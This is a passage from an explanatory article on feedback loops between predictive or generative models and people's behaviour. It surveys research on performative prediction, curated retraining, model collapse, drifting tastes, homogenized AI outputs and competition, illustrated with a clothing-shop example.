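The feedback loop persists under competition, though. Suppose n identical shops plan ahead, and demand at each depends on the average display share across all of them. One shop alone chooses 50%. Two shops choose 36% each and ten choose 30% each, because each shop gets only part of the benefit of making the style popular. As n grows, the share approaches 28.6%, the same stable point that a single shop reaches by plain retraining. It doesn't return to 20%, because the shops together still affect demand even if no single one does. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this result for firms that share customers equally, and add that colluding firms would return to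 the monopoly outcome.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in online search. Their question came from the case in which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged search pages at random before people saw them. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks with it, nearly all of them on Google.

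Moving the top result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google shows a shopping box, a lower place combined with added ads and boxes reduced the top result's clicks by 66%, but these searches made up only 3.2% of the data.

In every order tested, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. All the orders were therefore close to performatively stable, and a search engine that ranked pages purely by clicks would tend to keep whatever order it started with. Quality still mattered, since Google's top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

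This is strong evidence that display changes what people click on, but it implies less about taste. The researchers recruited the volunteers personally or by email, and people searching for a web page may behave differently from people choosing a dress. More importantly, the analysis assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect what the same person does in later searches, so the experiment measures an immediate response and can't detect a lasting change in preferences.

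### Effects that build up

The basic theory also assumes that deploying a given model always produces the same data, whatever the firm did before. This is reasonable for people clicking on what is in front of them, but it describes poorly how people come to like something.

If the shop's customers respond slowly, so that demand moves only halfway each season towards 0.2 + 0.3s, the style's share still settles at 28.6% but takes longer to get there. If each season's display instead adds 0.3s to demand permanently, the share grows by 30% a season, from 20% to 26%, 34% and then 44%, until the style fills the display in the eighth season. The shop's figures for the first two seasons are the same in the original and permanent cases, so it couldn't yet tell whether it was causing a temporary effect or a lasting one. If it removed the display, demand would return to 0.2 in the original case but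 stay up in the permanent one.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) extends the theory to data that depend on earlier models as well as the current one. Retraining still converges if the data aren't too sensitive to that history or to the firm's choices. But according to the paper, there is no clear way to check this in practice, and its guarantees should be read as conditional statements.

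### Which loops settle, and what firms can learn from them

Farina and Perdomo (2026) later relaxed the convergence condition in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removing every assumption about how people respond, including that they respond gradually. When people respond strongly, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute, but Farina and Perdomo showed that a random mixture of models can be stable.

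The result applies to any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight on the same data. If a firm picks at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced, no other model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data those models generated. This also holds when responses depend on history.

If a shop retrains on last season alone, its forecast for the style that people want only while it is rare swings between 0 and 1. If it trains on all its past seasons, the forecast rises whenever the average outcome so far is below one half and falls whenever the average is above, so it hovers around one half. Farina and Perdomo take this as a reason why common training methods tend to prevent runaway loops. However, stability in their sense only requires that the firm's own data give it no reason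 to switch, so it is compatible with a large effect on customers.

Firms also often test a system on some customers before giving it to everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, asked how well results from such a sample carry over when the sample, the wider population or both react to the predictions. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted and the population does the opposite. For example, a style could sell well in the trial shops because they displayed it heavily, then flop nationally because it has become too common.

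Rodemann and colleagues proved limits on how wrong a model can be after its predictions change the population. They illustrated these limits with German employment records, using a case where officials assign people to job training based on predicted unemployment risk. The limits become looser as the predictions move more people into training, so there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. Surprisingly, retraining the model on the sample that has already reacted can tighten the limits.

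### Accurate forecasts that harm people

A stable model can be accurate and still be bad for the people it makes predictions about. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give a medical example. A model predicts that a patient will probably die, so the doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the hospital's records, even if treatment would have saved the patient.

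Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model. The shop at 28.6%, for example, has a perfect forecast. Moving to the optimal point wouldn't necessarily help customers, since the loss measures what the firm wants. Hardt and colleagues mention a platform that raises engagement by recommending addictive content, which would count as an improvement by the platform's own measure.

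### Does retraining favour what people really like?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives an optimistic answer under certain conditions. Suppose average sales of a style are q + bh, where q is its appeal regardless of the model, h is the model's forecast and b is how strongly the forecast affects sales. If b is between −1 and 1, retraining leads to a forecast of q/(1 − b). For the shop, this is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286.

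If b is the same for every style, all the forecasts end up inflated by the same factor. A style with twice the appeal of another will have twice the forecast, so the firm ranks the styles correctly even though the levels are wrong. This remains true when b is above 1, if the firm's training includes a large enough penalty for high forecasts.

Hardt also shows how a firm could measure its influence from three successive forecasts. The shop's forecasts were 0, 0.20 and 0.26, and dividing the second rise by the first gives 0.06/0.20 = 0.3, which is b. The method assumes that appeal and influence stay constant. A shop whose displays permanently raised demand would have recorded the same three numbers and wrongly concluded that its share would settle at 28.6%.

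The optimistic result also depends on b being equal across styles, and there is little reason to expect this of clothes. A bright print may gain much more from a window display than a plain shirt does. Hardt's formula allows for such differences, and the table applies it to two styles that don't compete for space. Style A has an appeal of 0.2 and style B 0.1.

| Effect of the forecast on sales | Final forecast for A | Final forecast for B | A's share of the total |
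|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.100 | 67% |
| Equal (b = 0.3 for both) | 0.286 | 0.143 | 67% |
| Stronger for A (0.5 and 0.1) | 0.400 | 0.111 | 78% |
| Stronger for B (0.1 and 0.6) | 0.222 | 0.250 | 47% |

All four rows are performatively stable, and their forecasts are accurate. When the effect is equal for both styles, the loop leaves variety in sales unchanged. When it is stronger for A, sales become more concentrated. When it is stronger for B, the less appealing style, B overtakes A, so the loop steers purchases while making them more even. The theory allows variety to narrow, widen or stay the same, depending on how people respond to seeing more of each design.

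## What happens when the generator and its customers' preferences change together?

Retraining a sales forecast changes how much of each style a shop displays, while retraining a generator on customers' choices also changes which designs they can choose from. Researchers studying retrained generators first assumed that people's tastes stay fixed, and have only recently allowed for tastes that change as well.

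### Retraining on what people pick

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models a generator that makes several candidates. A person picks one, and the next version of the generator learns from the picks. This already happens with pictures. The image generator Midjourney offers four images per prompt, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the ones that users chose to enlarge.

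People in the model choose by the formula that reward models use, so their chance of picking a design with score r is proportional to eʳ. If there are many candidates, each round of retraining multiplies a design's share of the output by eʳ, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. After t rounds, the output is the same as if the firm had tuned the original generator once against a reward model with a KL penalty of weight 1/t, although nobody has built a reward model or set out to maximise anything. With stripes scoring 1 point higher, the generator of striped and plain shirts goes from an even split to 73% stripes after one round, 88% after two and over 99% after five.

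The shift is slower with fewer candidates, because the shirts on offer are more often all the same. One round gives 68% stripes with four candidates and 62% with two.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of eʳ rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K · Var(eʳ)/e^(r*)

where K is the number of candidates, Var is the variance across the generator's output and r* is the highest score. The average therefore keeps rising for as long as some designs score better than others, and in the limit only the top-scoring designs remain. If several designs tie for the top, they keep their original proportions. Variety survives among things people like exactly equally, but even a slight preference eventually eliminates the less popular design.

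An experiment tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats, with an image classifier in place of people. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. When it instead favoured any picture it could classify confidently, the mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, because some were easier for the classifier to recognise. Similarly, if a shop's customers pick the clearest pictures, garments that photograph well could spread.

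### Why this is not model collapse

"Model collapse" usually refers to the decay of generators that learn from earlier generators' output, which can happen even if people don't select any of that output. In *Position*, a critique of this research, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term across 28 papers, including rising error, shrinking variance and the loss of rare examples.

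In the simplest case, a program fits a bell curve to some data, draws the same number of new points from the curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. Each sample is slightly unrepresentative and the errors build up, so the average wanders and the spread shrinks towards zero. Designs can lose variety in the same way. If a print makes up 1% of a generator's output, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 designs won't include it, and a generator trained only on that sample has no example of it to learn from. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists three causes of collapse: this kind of sampling error, limits on what a model can represent, and limits on how well training fits it to the data.

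*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that diversity vanishes with probability one under repeated retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues had already pointed out that many of the best-known papers on collapse assume developers discard all earlier data each round. In practice, developers add generated data to a growing stock of real data. This avoids the worst outcomes, though rare examples are still at risk.

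Larger samples reduce the loss from sampling error but not the effect of curation, since the striped shirts reach 99% even with unlimited data. Curation removes the designs people like less, even if they were common at the start, while sampling error removes those that happen to be rare.

### Adding drift in tastes

Wei and colleagues add drifting preferences to this cycle of picking and retraining. They describe each design x by a list of features, φ(x), and people's preferences by a list of weights, w. These combine into a score, r(x), as in Kang and colleagues' fashion recommender. Each round has three steps.

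1. **Choice.** The probability of picking a candidate is proportional to exp(τ · r(x)). The sharpness τ sets how reliably people pick the design that scores higher.
2. **Retraining.** The new share of design x is (1 − η) · p_ref(x) + η · p(x) · H(x). Here p(x) is its old share, p_ref(x) is its share of the reference data, and η is the fraction of training data that comes from people's picks. H(x) is the boost from being picked. With many candidates, it equals exp(τ · r(x)) divided by the average of that quantity over the generator's output.
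3. **Drift.** The new weights are (1 − δ) · w + δ · m, where m is the average feature list of the new output and δ is the drift rate.

In the drift step, people's preferences move towards the designs they see, whether or not they like them. This strong assumption is why a common design can beat a preferred one.

### A common design against a preferred one

Suppose a generator makes two designs, A and B, with unrelated features, and 80% of its output is A. The preference weights are 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, so people who see one of each pick B 52.5% of the time. There are many candidates, the sharpness is 1, the drift rate is 0.5, and the firm trains only on people's picks.

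If tastes are fixed, the ratio of A to B falls by about 10% each round. B overtakes A in round 14 and makes up 90% of the output by round 36.

If tastes drift, the first retraining still cuts A's share to 78%. But people then see output that is 78% A, so the weight on A moves halfway from 0.45 to 0.78, reaching about 0.62. A is now both preferred and common, and each advantage reinforces the other from then on.

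| Round | A's share of output, fixed tastes | A's share of output, drifting tastes | Weight on A, drifting tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 78% | 78% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 77% | 82% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 71% | 96% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 60% | over 99.9% | over 0.99 |
| 20 | 35% | over 99.9% | over 0.99 |

A wins even though people preferred B at first. The firm's records would look reassuring throughout, because after the first round customers do prefer the design the firm is making more of.

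The generator's output ends up much narrower than people's tastes. Once the weights have moved entirely to A, the generator no longer makes B, even though people who see both designs on equal terms still pick B 27% of the time. With fixed tastes, too, a 52.5% preference for B eventually leads the generator to stop making A.

A can still win when tastes drift slowly. At a drift rate of 0.02, its share falls to 71% before recovering. At 0.01, tastes change too slowly to stop B from taking over. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly exposure changes customers' tastes compared with how quickly the firm retrains.

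### The theorem on winner lock-in

Without reference data, the system can settle on any single design. The generator then makes only that design, people's preference weights match its features, and further retraining changes nothing, much as at a performatively stable point. Wei and colleagues proved that a design is certain to take over in this way, which they call "winner lock-in", if it starts with nearly all of the output and people's weights start close to its features.

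The guarantee requires a closer start when the designs are more similar. For two unrelated designs in the setting above, A must start with more than 87.5% of the output, and the weights must start within a distance of 0.25 from A's features. The 80/20 example meets neither condition, so the theorem doesn't predict its outcome, which was calculated round by round. By round 4, A has 93% of the output and the weights are 0.19 away, so the theorem applies from then on. If the two designs were so similar that people who fully favoured A still gave B 80% of A's score, A would have to start with more than 97.5% of the output.

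The theorem fails if two designs have identical features. People can't tell them apart, so any split between them can persist. The process locks in a set of features, such as a cut or a colour, and several garments that share those features can remain on sale.

### How much reference data is enough?

If some of the training data comes from outside the loop in every round, no design in that data can disappear, because its share can't fall below (1 − η) · p_ref(x). With many candidates and fixed tastes, its final share is

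(1 − η) · p_ref(x) · Z / (Z − η · exp(τ · r(x)))

where Z is the average of exp(τ · r) over the final output. If half of the training data is reference data, split evenly between A and B, then B ends up with 52.5% of the output instead of all of it.

For drifting tastes, Wei and colleagues proved that enough reference data leads to a single end point from any start. Their condition is

η · (L₁ + 2L₂) < 1

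where L₁ = 2e^(2τ) · (2 + e^(2τ)) limits how strongly a change in the output affects the next output, and L₂ = 2τ · e^(4τ) does the same for a change in preferences. The condition is extremely cautious. At a sharpness of 1, it requires more than 99.7% of the training data to come from outside.

The two-design example needs far less reference data. If the reference data are evenly split and make up at least a third of the training data, there is a single end point, where output and preferences are both half A and half B. If they make up only a fifth, there are two possible end points, and from the 80/20 start A settles at about 81% of the output. A modest amount of reference data therefore prevents total lock-in but can leave the early leader well ahead.

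The firm's choice of outside designs also matters. If reference data makes up half of the training data and 80% of that reference data is A, then A ends up with 86.5% of the output. The same end point follows from any starting preferences, so the tastes people began with have no influence on the result. The people who choose the reference data largely decide where taste settles.

### Tests with simulated users

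Wei and colleagues ran the loop with real image and text generators but simulated users, whose preferences were a list of numbers that followed the choice and drift formulas.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the model generated 10,000 images each round, and 5,000 were kept for training. Simulated users who wanted only aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and the same happened with cats when users wanted cats. The share of aeroplanes levelled off at around 50% when half of the training data was real photographs, and all ten classes stayed close to equal when 90% of the data was real. A different type of image generator reached about 59% aeroplanes in ten rounds, partly because its pictures became blurry and the classifier's confidence in them fell. When GPT-2, a small language model, wrote short news texts for users who preferred sport, sport rose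 above 90% of the output within ten rounds.

These tests are better evidence for curation than for drifting tastes. The drift rate in the main runs was only 0.01, so at least 82% of the original preferences remained after 20 rounds. In the runs without reference data, the class that users wanted at the start won, so supply never overturned a preference as it does in the 80/20 example. Raising the drift rate to 0.3 slowed lock-in. The output was evenly mixed at first and pulled users towards indifference, and the growing number of aeroplanes pulled them back only later.

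The researchers also asked how to choose reference data cheaply. They assigned made-up collection costs to each class and required frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output. When the reference data was an even mix of photographs and made up half of the training data, all four classes ended up below 8%. When it consisted almost entirely of those four classes and made up only a third of the training data, all four stayed above 8%, at about 7% higher cost. In the news test, a similar design kept world news at only 14%, short of the 15% target.

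The nearest evidence from real users is about beliefs rather than taste. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled people who learn from a chatbot that also learns from them, with each side mistaking the other's view for independent evidence. In their model, false beliefs lock in if the number of users, multiplied by the chatbot's trust in them and their trust in it, is above 1. With 100 users, this happens if each side gives the other's view slightly more than a tenth of its stated weight. In records of real ChatGPT conversations, the researchers found lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after new versions were released, but also increases over time in some cases. The drops are weak evidence of a loop, because a new version can change how people use a chatbot in many ways.

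### Drift with a fixed catalogue

Tastes can also collapse when the system only recommends existing items. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a person and an item as two arrows of length 1. The person's affinity for the item, a, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Seeing an item they like turns the person's arrow towards the item's, and seeing one they dislike turns it away. If the system keeps recommending the same item, 1/a² − 1 shrinks by a factor of (1 + s)² each time, where s is the step size. With a step size of 0.5, an affinity of 0.3 grows to 0.92 after five recommendations.

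A recommender in this model needs little information about people's preferences, because a person will come to love any recommended item that they already like a little. If each user keeps getting the closest item in the catalogue, users with the same closest item become alike, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". But different users can gather around different items, so variety across the population may survive. Wei and colleagues' model rules out this variety because it assumes one generator and one set of preferences for everybody.

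A recommender with a fixed catalogue can also hold a person's taste roughly in place by choosing at random between items on either side of it, whereas showing only the nearest item pulls the taste towards that item. This works if the catalogue is rich enough and people become less impressionable over time. The recommender has to be designed for this, because maximising affinity does not require keeping tastes stable.

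### What would stop lock-in, and what would only slow it?

Both models leave out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, and point out that boredom works against the loop, because a design loses appeal as it becomes common. To see how strong boredom must be to prevent lock-in, suppose it lowers each design's score in the 80/20 example by a multiple of the design's share of the output. With a multiple of 0.5, A still wins, but takes 15 rounds instead of 7 to reach 99%. With 1.5, the output returns to an even split. The dividing line is 1, where a design loses as much appeal by being common as it gains from exposure, and below that boredom only slows lock-in.

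Some customers want to look different from everyone else. Wei and colleagues suggest giving each group its own preferences, all feeding the same generator, but don't work out the consequences. In the two-design example, suppose A has almost replaced B and some customers want only B. With many candidates, B recovers if these customers make up more than 27% of the total. With only two candidates, they need to make up more than half, because they rarely see a B. A smaller group delays the loss of B but can't prevent it unless the firm trains a separate generator on that group's picks.

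Designers who bring in outside ideas act as reference data, so they can stop lock-in if they contribute enough in every round. A single fresh collection only restarts the same process from a new point. Curation cannot recover a lost design by itself, because it multiplies existing shares and a lost design's share is zero. Ideas that seem to come from outside may also be the loop's own output, as when a designer studies the firm's bestsellers or a web search returns other firms' generated pictures. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) makes a related point about networks of models. A model can learn entirely from generated data without collapsing, provided that the data trace back only to stable sources.

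Competition gives firms a reason to make what their rivals neglect. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) illustrates this with the word game Scattergories, in which an answer scores only if nobody else gives it. Raghavan proves that when firms lose by making the same thing, stronger competition produces more variety, though still less than would be best for society. In the 80/20 example, 27% of people would still pick B after lock-in. If customers choose a design first and then split evenly between its sellers, three firms will all make A, because each gets a third of the market, more than the 27% it would get by switching to B. With a fourth firm, each would get only a quarter, so one of them would gain by switching. Enough competition can therefore stop lock-in, as long as customers see the rival's design beside the common one.

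This pressure weakens if the competitors use the same generators. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, analysed platforms that choose from a shared pool of models. In one example, two platforms use different models until a third is added. Both then switch to the new one, and average quality for users falls slightly, from 0.85 to 0.84. They also show that every platform may settle on the same model if enough customers share one taste. The threshold is two-thirds of customers when the model's lead with that group is as large as the biggest difference between models for anyone else. If drift makes customers more alike, it also reduces the reward for being different.

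Firms may also train their models on one another's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that do this while tastes stay fixed. If both train on enough real data, they settle at a single stable point. But using more human picks to train one model can make its output fit its own users' preferences less well, because the change affects the other model's output, which then feeds back into the first. Competitors that copy each other in this way are partly in the same feedback loop, so counting them as separate sources of ideas would overstate the variety that competition brings.

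## Do generative models narrow designs even without sales data?

Retraining on customers' picks narrows a generator's output, but a generator may also produce designs that resemble each other before it is trained on any sales data. A firm whose range shrinks after it adopts AI could then blame its sales data for narrowing that would have happened without that data. Most of the evidence is about writing, where similarity is easy to measure, with less about pictures and products.

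### Better stories that were more alike

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. A random third wrote without AI, a third could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

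Stories by writers who could get five ideas from a generative model scored 8.1% higher on novelty than unaided stories and 9.0% higher on usefulness, which here meant roughly how publishable they seemed. Writers who did badly on a creativity test gained the most, while the most creative writers hardly gained.

To measure how alike the stories were, Doshi and Hauser converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. They then calculated its cosine similarity to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means the two lists point in more similar directions. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small on that scale, but the unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so they equal 11% and 9% of that span. The stories also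 moved about 5% closer to the AI's ideas, which suggests that writers anchored on what they received.

The effect depends on how people set up the AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with 300 plots written by an AI playing ten different characters. Stories based on them were about as varied as stories by people working alone, so at least part of the original loss of variety came from giving every writer ideas from one model prompted in one way.

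### How similar are different models?

A market with many generators could stay varied even when each one produces similar outputs, if the outputs differ from model to model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, and reported 25 of the models in detail.

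For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the model's answers to that request had an average similarity above 0.8 out of 1. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a short description of a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

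These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request have to be. Random pairs of answers to different requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they don't share a topic, and Jiang and colleagues describe this figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a stricter comparison in the same data, using pairs of answers that responded to one request with different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. The original paper found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answers are therefore still more similar than this stricter comparison would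 predict, but by much less than the first comparison implied.

Jiang and colleagues described two groups of metaphors for time, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI label 2,150 of the original answers, 90% used a river, 3% involved weaving, and the rest were scattered over many rare ideas. Nobody has collected human answers to compare with these, though Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with online workers and suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. People might also choose the river most of the time, since it is a very old metaphor.

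### Pictures and products

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had an image generator draw a picture from a text, another model describe the picture, and the generator draw a new one from the description. They repeated this for 100 rounds in each run. They used 100 very different starting texts, each at seven randomness settings for the describing model, for a total of 700 runs.

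The final pictures from all the runs fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room. Sales feedback can't explain the drift, because neither model was learning during the runs and nobody was choosing between pictures.

The number 12 is less certain than the drift. It comes from a rule of thumb for choosing the number of groups, and the same rule gave 14 to 20 groups when applied to individual settings, each of which had only a seventh of the data. Similar drift appeared with 16 pairings of other models, and the size of each step depended far more on which model described the images than on which one generated them. Stories and drawings passed from person to person also drift towards familiar forms, as Hintze and colleagues point out. Few firms would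 run 100 rounds without supervision, but a firm that has software describe its bestsellers and then draw new designs from the descriptions runs one such round each season.

*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) is closer to product design. It studies "vibe coding", in which people build software by telling an AI what they want. Seventy-three people with 73 different design problems used the same tool and produced about a dozen distinct designs, despite explicit instructions to avoid a generic AI look. They still reported high satisfaction and a strong sense of authorship. The paper proposes that the tool returns to a few default styles and that people can't notice the repetition because they see only their own result. It did not test this explanation by experiment.

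Two other papers suggest why users may not correct the problem. *Design Theater* (2026) argues that design tools present repeated conventions as choices tailored to the user, which can make a standard layout seem original. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and Gao, 2026) argues that effortless generation worsens the sameness, and recommends adding steps that prompt people to question the default.

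### Why preference tuning favours the majority

Developers have often tuned a generator on people's choices between outputs before a retailer uses it. This tuning can exaggerate a majority preference even when the reward model is accurate, as in the example of striped and plain shirts. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, without a KL penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the generator give only the favoured answer.

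The penalty prevents this extreme but introduces a different bias, because it keeps the tuned generator close to the original. Even with a penalty weight of 1, the result matches people's preferences only if the original generator made the options equally often. Suppose it drew striped shirts 90% of the time and plain ones 10%, but 60% of shoppers prefer plain. The tuned generator then draws striped and plain shirts in the ratio 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6, so 86% of its shirts are striped even though most shoppers prefer plain.

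In an experiment with the language model Llama 2, Xiao and colleagues found that the original model's probabilities for pairs of answers were usually close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's were much more even. Real generators may therefore start with a less even split than the shirts do.

Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a reward for variety, so that the generator maximises the average of

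r(y) − log π(y)

where r(y) is the reward for output y and π(y) is the probability of producing it. The second term is larger for rarer outputs. The best solution makes π(y) proportional to e to the power r(y), which is the formula for how often people would pick each output, so a 51% preference leads to 51% of the output. The first version made one small model write gibberish, because a vast number of meaningless texts also count as variety. A second version applied the new term only to texts that the original model considered plausible. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama 2 and 41% for the smaller model.

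*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar explanation: maximising the average reward creates the pressure towards one output, and a KL penalty only counteracts that pressure. The proposed fix is to divide each reward by the probability of the output. The more often the generator makes a design, the smaller the reward for that design, so the generator learns to make designs in proportion to their original rewards.

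Both remedies rely on the reward model, which may be wrong about minority tastes. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each item, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people disagreed with one another. According to *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), image generators tuned too heavily towards a reward model's biases produce pictures that all share one style or are overexposed. The paper adjusts the reward to offset those biases and reports better variety as a result.

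### Getting variety back without retraining

Firms that license a generator usually can't change its training, but they can reword their prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor on 15 models and 12 topics. All five generally increased the spread of the answers' embeddings. The best one told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery and more than tripled one measure of how many independent directions the answers varied in. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Some of the added variety may therefore be in wording rather than content.

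For images, *FocusGen* (2026) has simulated people with different backgrounds critique a design, then refines it for each of them. Over five design tasks, the average distance between the resulting images was 58% greater than with a single generic critic. The increase was largest in interior design, at 180%, probably because image generators tend to default to modern minimalist rooms. Irrelevant images would also increase this distance, but human participants agreed that the sets looked more varied.

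### When competition rewards difference

Competition can push firms towards variety, as in the earlier example where one of four firms could earn more by abandoning the common design. In an example from Raghavan, one style is worth 3 and another 2, and firms that make the same style share its value equally. A firm with no rivals always makes the first style. If two firms both made it, each would earn 1.5, and either could earn 2 by switching to the second.

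Suppose each of the two firms makes the first style with probability p. A firm then earns 3(1 − p/2) on average from the first style and 1 + p from the second. These are equal when p is 0.8, so competition gives the second style 20% of production. The two firms together would satisfy the most demand if that share were 40%, so production is still less varied than is best. With a very large number of firms, production approaches a 60/40 split, the same as demand.

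The model assumes that all firms want the same thing from the tool and that being similar to a rival always costs money. The second assumption may not hold in fashion, where some people buy what they see others wearing. The model also assumes that rewording a prompt can change how often a tool makes each design but not the order from most to least common. Raghavan tested this last assumption on six small language models playing Scattergories, using 33 combinations of prompt and randomness setting for each. The order changed a little, but a clustering program still sorted all the results correctly by model. In this game, switching tools changed the answers more than rewording the prompt did. The overlap between models in *Artificial Hivemind* suggests that firms may gain less from switching when they want longer writing.

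Competition also changed which model was best. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi 3.5 only 68%, but Phi did better when there were enough opponents because it gave a wider range of valid answers. Raghavan found a similar pattern with four image generators that competed to draw app icons for customers. As the number of producers grew, they used more of the generators and their icons became less alike.

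More competitors don't always mean more variety, though. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models producers who choose both the type of item they make and its quality. A recommender gives each user the item that best fits their tastes, and each producer's profit is the number of users it wins minus its costs. An item of quality q costs q to the power β, so a higher β makes high quality more expensive.

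Suppose half the users care only about cut and half only about colour. An item that scores 1 on both has a quality of √2, because the two scores combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. It costs 2 to the power β/2, while two items that each score 1 on a single feature cost 2 in total. When β is above 2, the compromise is more expensive and producers specialise. For two equally large groups whose tastes are an angle θ apart, the threshold is

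β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

The threshold is 2 at 90 degrees, 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees. Below the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which every producer makes the same type of item for an average user. The number of producers doesn't affect the threshold, because a producer in this model can beat its rivals by making a better version of the same item.

Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that tastes are fixed, that the platform knows them exactly and that copies cost nothing. The last assumption suits songs better than dresses. If generative tools made it cheap to please everyone at once, β would fall and producers would have less reason to specialise. They would also have less reason to specialise if tastes drifted towards whatever people saw, because θ would shrink and the threshold for specialisation would rise.

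Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether rewarding originality changes how people use AI. They asked 400 people to write a short sales pitch for the same digital camera, half of them with a chatbot. Some competed for bonuses for the most original pitches, while others earned a bonus for meeting a quality standard. Among those with AI, competing for originality made the pitches significantly more varied on six of seven embedding measures. These writers still used the chatbot but copied less from it. In their median pitch, 67% of three-word sequences came from the AI, compared with 87% in the quality group.

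Even so, the pitches were less varied than those of people writing alone. A smaller experiment with 200 short stories had similar results, but the effect of the reward wasn't statistically significant. In both experiments, people's editing restored much of the variety missing from the AI's first drafts. People with more AI experience tended to copy more, so editing may restore less variety as people become familiar with the tools.

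### Separating the model's effect from the effect of sales

Jo and Raghavan varied AI access and the type of reward independently in one experiment. A study of the sales loop could vary the source of designs and the use of sales data in the same way. Some online shops would get their designs from people and others from a generator. Within each group, half the shops would base the next round on what sold, and half on the same number of designs picked at random. The random picks are necessary because retraining on a small sample reduces variety even if the sample is random. All the shops would start with the same range and give each design equal exposure.

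The table shows invented results after ten rounds, as the effective number of styles among all new designs, before anyone selects from them.

| Source of designs | Next round based on random picks | Next round based on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Human designers | 20 | 16 |
| Generator | 12 | 6 |

Here the generator alone cuts variety by 40% and sales feedback alone cuts it by 20%. If the two effects were independent, together they would leave 20 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 9.6 styles. A result of 6 would mean that sales feedback reduces variety more when a generator makes the designs. The study would need many shops in each group, because chance early sales could affect which styles any one shop ends up with. It would also need several generators and types of product. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for covering only a few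 fixed combinations of AI tools, tasks and users.

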